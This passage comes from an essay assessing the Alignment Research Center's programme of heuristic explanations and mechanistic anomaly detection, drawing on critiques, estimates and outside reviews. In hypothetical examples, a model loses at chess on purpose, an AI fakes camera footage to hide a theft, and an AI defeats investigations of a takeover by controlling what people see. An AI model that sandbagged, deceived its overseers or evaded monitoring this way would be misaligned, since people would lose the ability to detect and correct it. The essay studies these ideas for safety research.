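Matolcsi also raised a practical concern. Developers spend most of their training compute teaching a model to predict text, so ARC would have to start building its explanation during that stage, in a form general enough to explain any specific behaviour that appears later. If a company kept reusing a base model it had trained before ARC's method existed, there would be no explanation to build on. Matolcsi understood ARC to think that this could be fatal, and that the company might have to train a new model from scratch. The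 2026 plan depends just as heavily on access to the whole of training.

### Anomalies and rare events

ARC wanted to use its explanations to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes the obstacles to this. To make "unusual" precise, ARC often studied an easier case in which developers have a slow model T that they trust and a fast model U that they don't. An anomaly is then any answer from U that differs from T's, and the challenge is to detect it without running T.

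In Matolcsi's chess counterexample, the trusted slow model T searches every possible continuation of the game, which takes exponential time, and U is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine matching the activity inside U to parts of T's search, so he sees no way to detect whether U is losing on purpose. He concluded that a trusted slow model helps very little. Most of ARC's theoretical work in his last six months there had relied on having something like it.

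Without a trusted model, the method has to separate tampering from harmless novelty. Matolcsi imagined a thief who sends nanobots to take the diamond. The AI shoots them down with its own nanobots, and the diamond drops back into place. If no nanobots appeared in training, it is hard to say whether the diamond is safe "for the usual reason". His colleagues agreed that such events would cause false alarms. He expected false alarms even when a thief brought an unfamiliar drill, while they thought only stranger events would cause them. He then questioned whether they really disagreed, because nobody had an algorithm to make predictions about.

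ARC's proposed remedy relies on half-finished tampering looking inconsistent. If an AI plans to protect the diamond honestly, deleting half of its actions may let the thief succeed, but all the cameras will show the same thing. If the AI plans to fake the footage, deleting half of its actions may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. A predictor could therefore test a plan by forecasting what the cameras would show if only parts of it were carried out.

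Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw several problems:

- A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion possible subsets. He expected a good search method to deal with this.
- If the AI hires people to do the tampering, deleting the order to hire them removes all of the tampering at once, and the cameras agree.
- A thief may tamper with the cameras too. An honest AI defends every camera, but half of its plan defends only half of them, so the pictures conflict and the honest plan looks dishonest.
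- Researchers could delete parts of a plan without having any theory of explanations, so he did not see why ARC's main project was needed.

ARC had no answer to the example of the thief who tampers. The 2025 reply also lists false alarms among the objections its author found most serious. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has recently spent little time on how to use explanations this way, because he expects that finding them will be the bottleneck.

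Matolcsi's third post, *Low probability estimation*, is about estimating the chance of rare events. The ARC staff member worried most that small estimates would get "lost in the noise". If the true chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, an estimate is useless when errors elsewhere in the calculation add up to one in a thousand. Asked about ARC's experiments on rare outputs in language models, Matolcsi praised the paper but called its main result negative for ARC's ideas, because the method inspired by those ideas did worse than the baseline. He added that these were only first experiments and were not conclusive.

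### The odds of success

According to Matolcsi, ARC staff usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, but he gives it about zero. He admits that this may sound overconfident, but says the stakes are so high that even a small chance would have obliged him to keep working there. He therefore decided to rely on his own view of the problem and not raise his estimate to allow for the possibility that he was wrong. His estimate is thus a justification for leaving as well as a forecast.

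His pessimism comes more from how much is missing than from any single objection. He used to compare ARC to a team building a bridge across the Atlantic. Some of its researchers were laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks, while others in New York planned how to use arguments that nobody yet knew how to write. His colleagues were more optimistic about the distance between the two. A researcher who first interned at ARC in 2022 wrote on ARC's own site that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since then.

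When Christiano returned as executive director in the second half of 2026, he published his own estimate, giving ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. ARC would have to achieve them before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers unnecessary.

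He divides the project into two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he considers less likely than not. He regards ARC as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he thinks has a 20 to 30 percent chance. Overall, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

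In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method that appears to work in the worst case. His new estimate is lower, but it has a deadline and covers only one approach, so the difference does not show that he has become more pessimistic.

Christiano has an obvious stake in the estimate, since he runs ARC and the same post invites readers to apply for jobs there. When the stakes are this high, one in ten can be a strong recruiting argument, even though a promoter would normally claim better odds. Matolcsi makes the same point from the other side in his remark about his own figure.

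In November 2026, after joining OpenAI's board but speaking as a private citizen, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. By Patel's summary, he also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control, and the hope is that AIs will work out a solution as they improve. If he is right about the timing, superintelligence could arrive before ARC's researchers finish testing their main idea.

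Matolcsi also suggests judging ARC's results by a lower standard, as ordinary interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. Most researchers in that field have no detailed plan for solving alignment, and he thinks it would be unfair to rate ARC below them because it has a plan that may fail. He sees a decent chance that ARC's work will produce something useful along the way, as earlier interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into simpler features. But he considers this a poor reason to pursue a plan that is very unlikely to work, and he believes ARC's staff would agree.

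### What visitors and critics could see

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a favourable account by a statistical physicist who spent two weeks at ARC at Mike Winer's invitation. The physicist had struggled to connect ARC's early work on latent knowledge to any experiment, but found the newer problems "astonishingly concrete". Much of the day went into arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard, and ARC assigned the visitor some small projects that suited a physics background. This is good evidence that ARC has turned part of its programme into problems that a newcomer can start on quickly, but a two-week visit could not show whether solving them leads to safer AI.

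Even after a work trial of about three months at ARC, one mathematician was convinced that the theory of heuristic arguments made no sense. The mathematician thought that statistical reasoning and logical proof were separate subjects, and that examples such as the twin primes did not show that one theory could cover both. The mathematician publicly withdrew this objection in 2025, after talking with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle.

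The question of why a circuit has a surprising property changed the mathematician's mind. A circuit might output 1 unusually often because its last layer contains more OR gates than AND gates, since an OR gate outputs 1 for three quarters of random inputs. Another circuit might always output 0 because some theorem is true. A complete list of reasons would need both statistics and proofs. The mathematician still expected cryptography and the limits of logic to rule out the most ambitious versions, and did not think ARC had exciting enough results yet. But the mathematician had also missed a basic idea of ARC's for months, despite having full access and making a point of trying to understand ARC's ideas.

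People who rely on published work miss other things. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of personal research notes, mentions a theorem whose proof ARC had not written down, although the author and others were "pretty confident" they had one. A section of the notes called "Breaking ARC" begins with a problem that the author had thought could be hard enough to be lethal to the whole approach.

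Critics who replied to Christiano's announcement mostly questioned what explanations could achieve. One argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and their circumstances. In this critic's view, following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and the model's weights don't determine which. Christiano told another commenter that ARC was starting with precisely defined questions and would move on to observable events, then to claims like "the diamond is really there", for which nobody has a good definition. He had some ideas about that last step but called them "far from a complete story".

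He gave the example of a chess program that stops trying to win. An explanation of the program would never show directly that it had stopped trying. But the explanation would capture how trying affects the result, so the program's estimated chance of winning a particular game would be lower. Similarly, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model starts to take over. This works only if the investigation would uncover the takeover, and an AI that controls what people see could prevent this.

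### Funding, peer review and academic uptake

There are few signs of wider support. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that between one and ten people work full-time on heuristic explanations, the category that covers ARC's programme. It lists five publications for the year, including Matolcsi's critique, and names no other critics. By comparison, it estimates that 50 to 100 people work on sparse coding, the field that uses sparse autoencoders, and lists 44 publications. It lists the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly" and names none for heuristic explanations.

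These numbers measure popularity more than progress. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the topics. In their entry on heuristic explanations, they also suggest that the resulting methods could be readable by humans, which ARC does not expect. The missing funder does not mean ARC lacks money, since it has offered large prizes and Christiano expects it to grow quickly. And if outsiders find the work hard to assess, that may be why it has few critics.

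ARC's ideas have spread further than its current methods. Arb estimates that 20 to 40 people work on getting models to reveal what they know, and its list of publications in that area includes software for eliciting latent knowledge. Elsewhere it lists an experimental paper on mechanistic anomaly detection in language models by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose. Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the no-coincidence conjecture shows that academic computer scientists find at least one of ARC's theoretical questions worth studying. These examples show that ARC has posed problems other people can use, but they are little evidence of whether heuristic arguments will solve them.

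ARC has also submitted some of its work to peer review. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference, accepted *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* as a poster in 2025. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton mentions presenting the same line of work at a workshop on language models with safety guarantees. Reviewers could check whether the experiments supported the paper's comparison of methods, but they did not have to decide whether ARC's larger plan would work. Matolcsi counts the result they approved as evidence against that plan.

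### A test that both sides accept

In 2022 Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, told Christiano that alignment researchers get too little feedback because their concepts are so abstract. Christiano disagreed, arguing that if an approach depends on understanding what happens inside a model, researchers can find out whether they can understand models that are not yet dangerous.

Matolcsi described a test of this kind in 2025. He would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if ARC found one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and he would then have some hope for more realistic cases. If the method worked for only one task, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, he would still be impressed but would want to study it before changing his mind by much. He also did some of the work behind ARC's *AlgZoo*, the collection of tiny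 networks on which ARC has since tried to pass such a test.

In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone" and that ARC cannot yet succeed even with the simplest ones. This assessment is stricter than ARC's earlier statement that it more or less fully understood a network with 32 parameters. He also says that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that does not scale as well as training.

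One commenter claimed, in a summary written by an AI system, to have already explained the 432-parameter network. According to the summary, the network's accuracy calculated from the weights is 0.953019, and random sampling gives exactly the same figure. This match is suspicious because an accuracy estimated from a million random samples would typically be off by about 0.0002, so an independent calculation should differ from it in the fourth decimal place. The match suggests that both figures came from counting errors in the same samples. The code is private, so outsiders cannot check this.

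The 2026 reply to Matolcsi describes ARC's new answers as "more falsifiable", and in one respect they are, because ARC can no longer blame an empirical regularity if it fails to explain a purely computational system. Christiano adds that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, which means during 2027. He does not say which result, if still missing by then, would lead ARC to conclude that the approach had failed. Winer's warning about the lack of a well-understood example sets no deadline.
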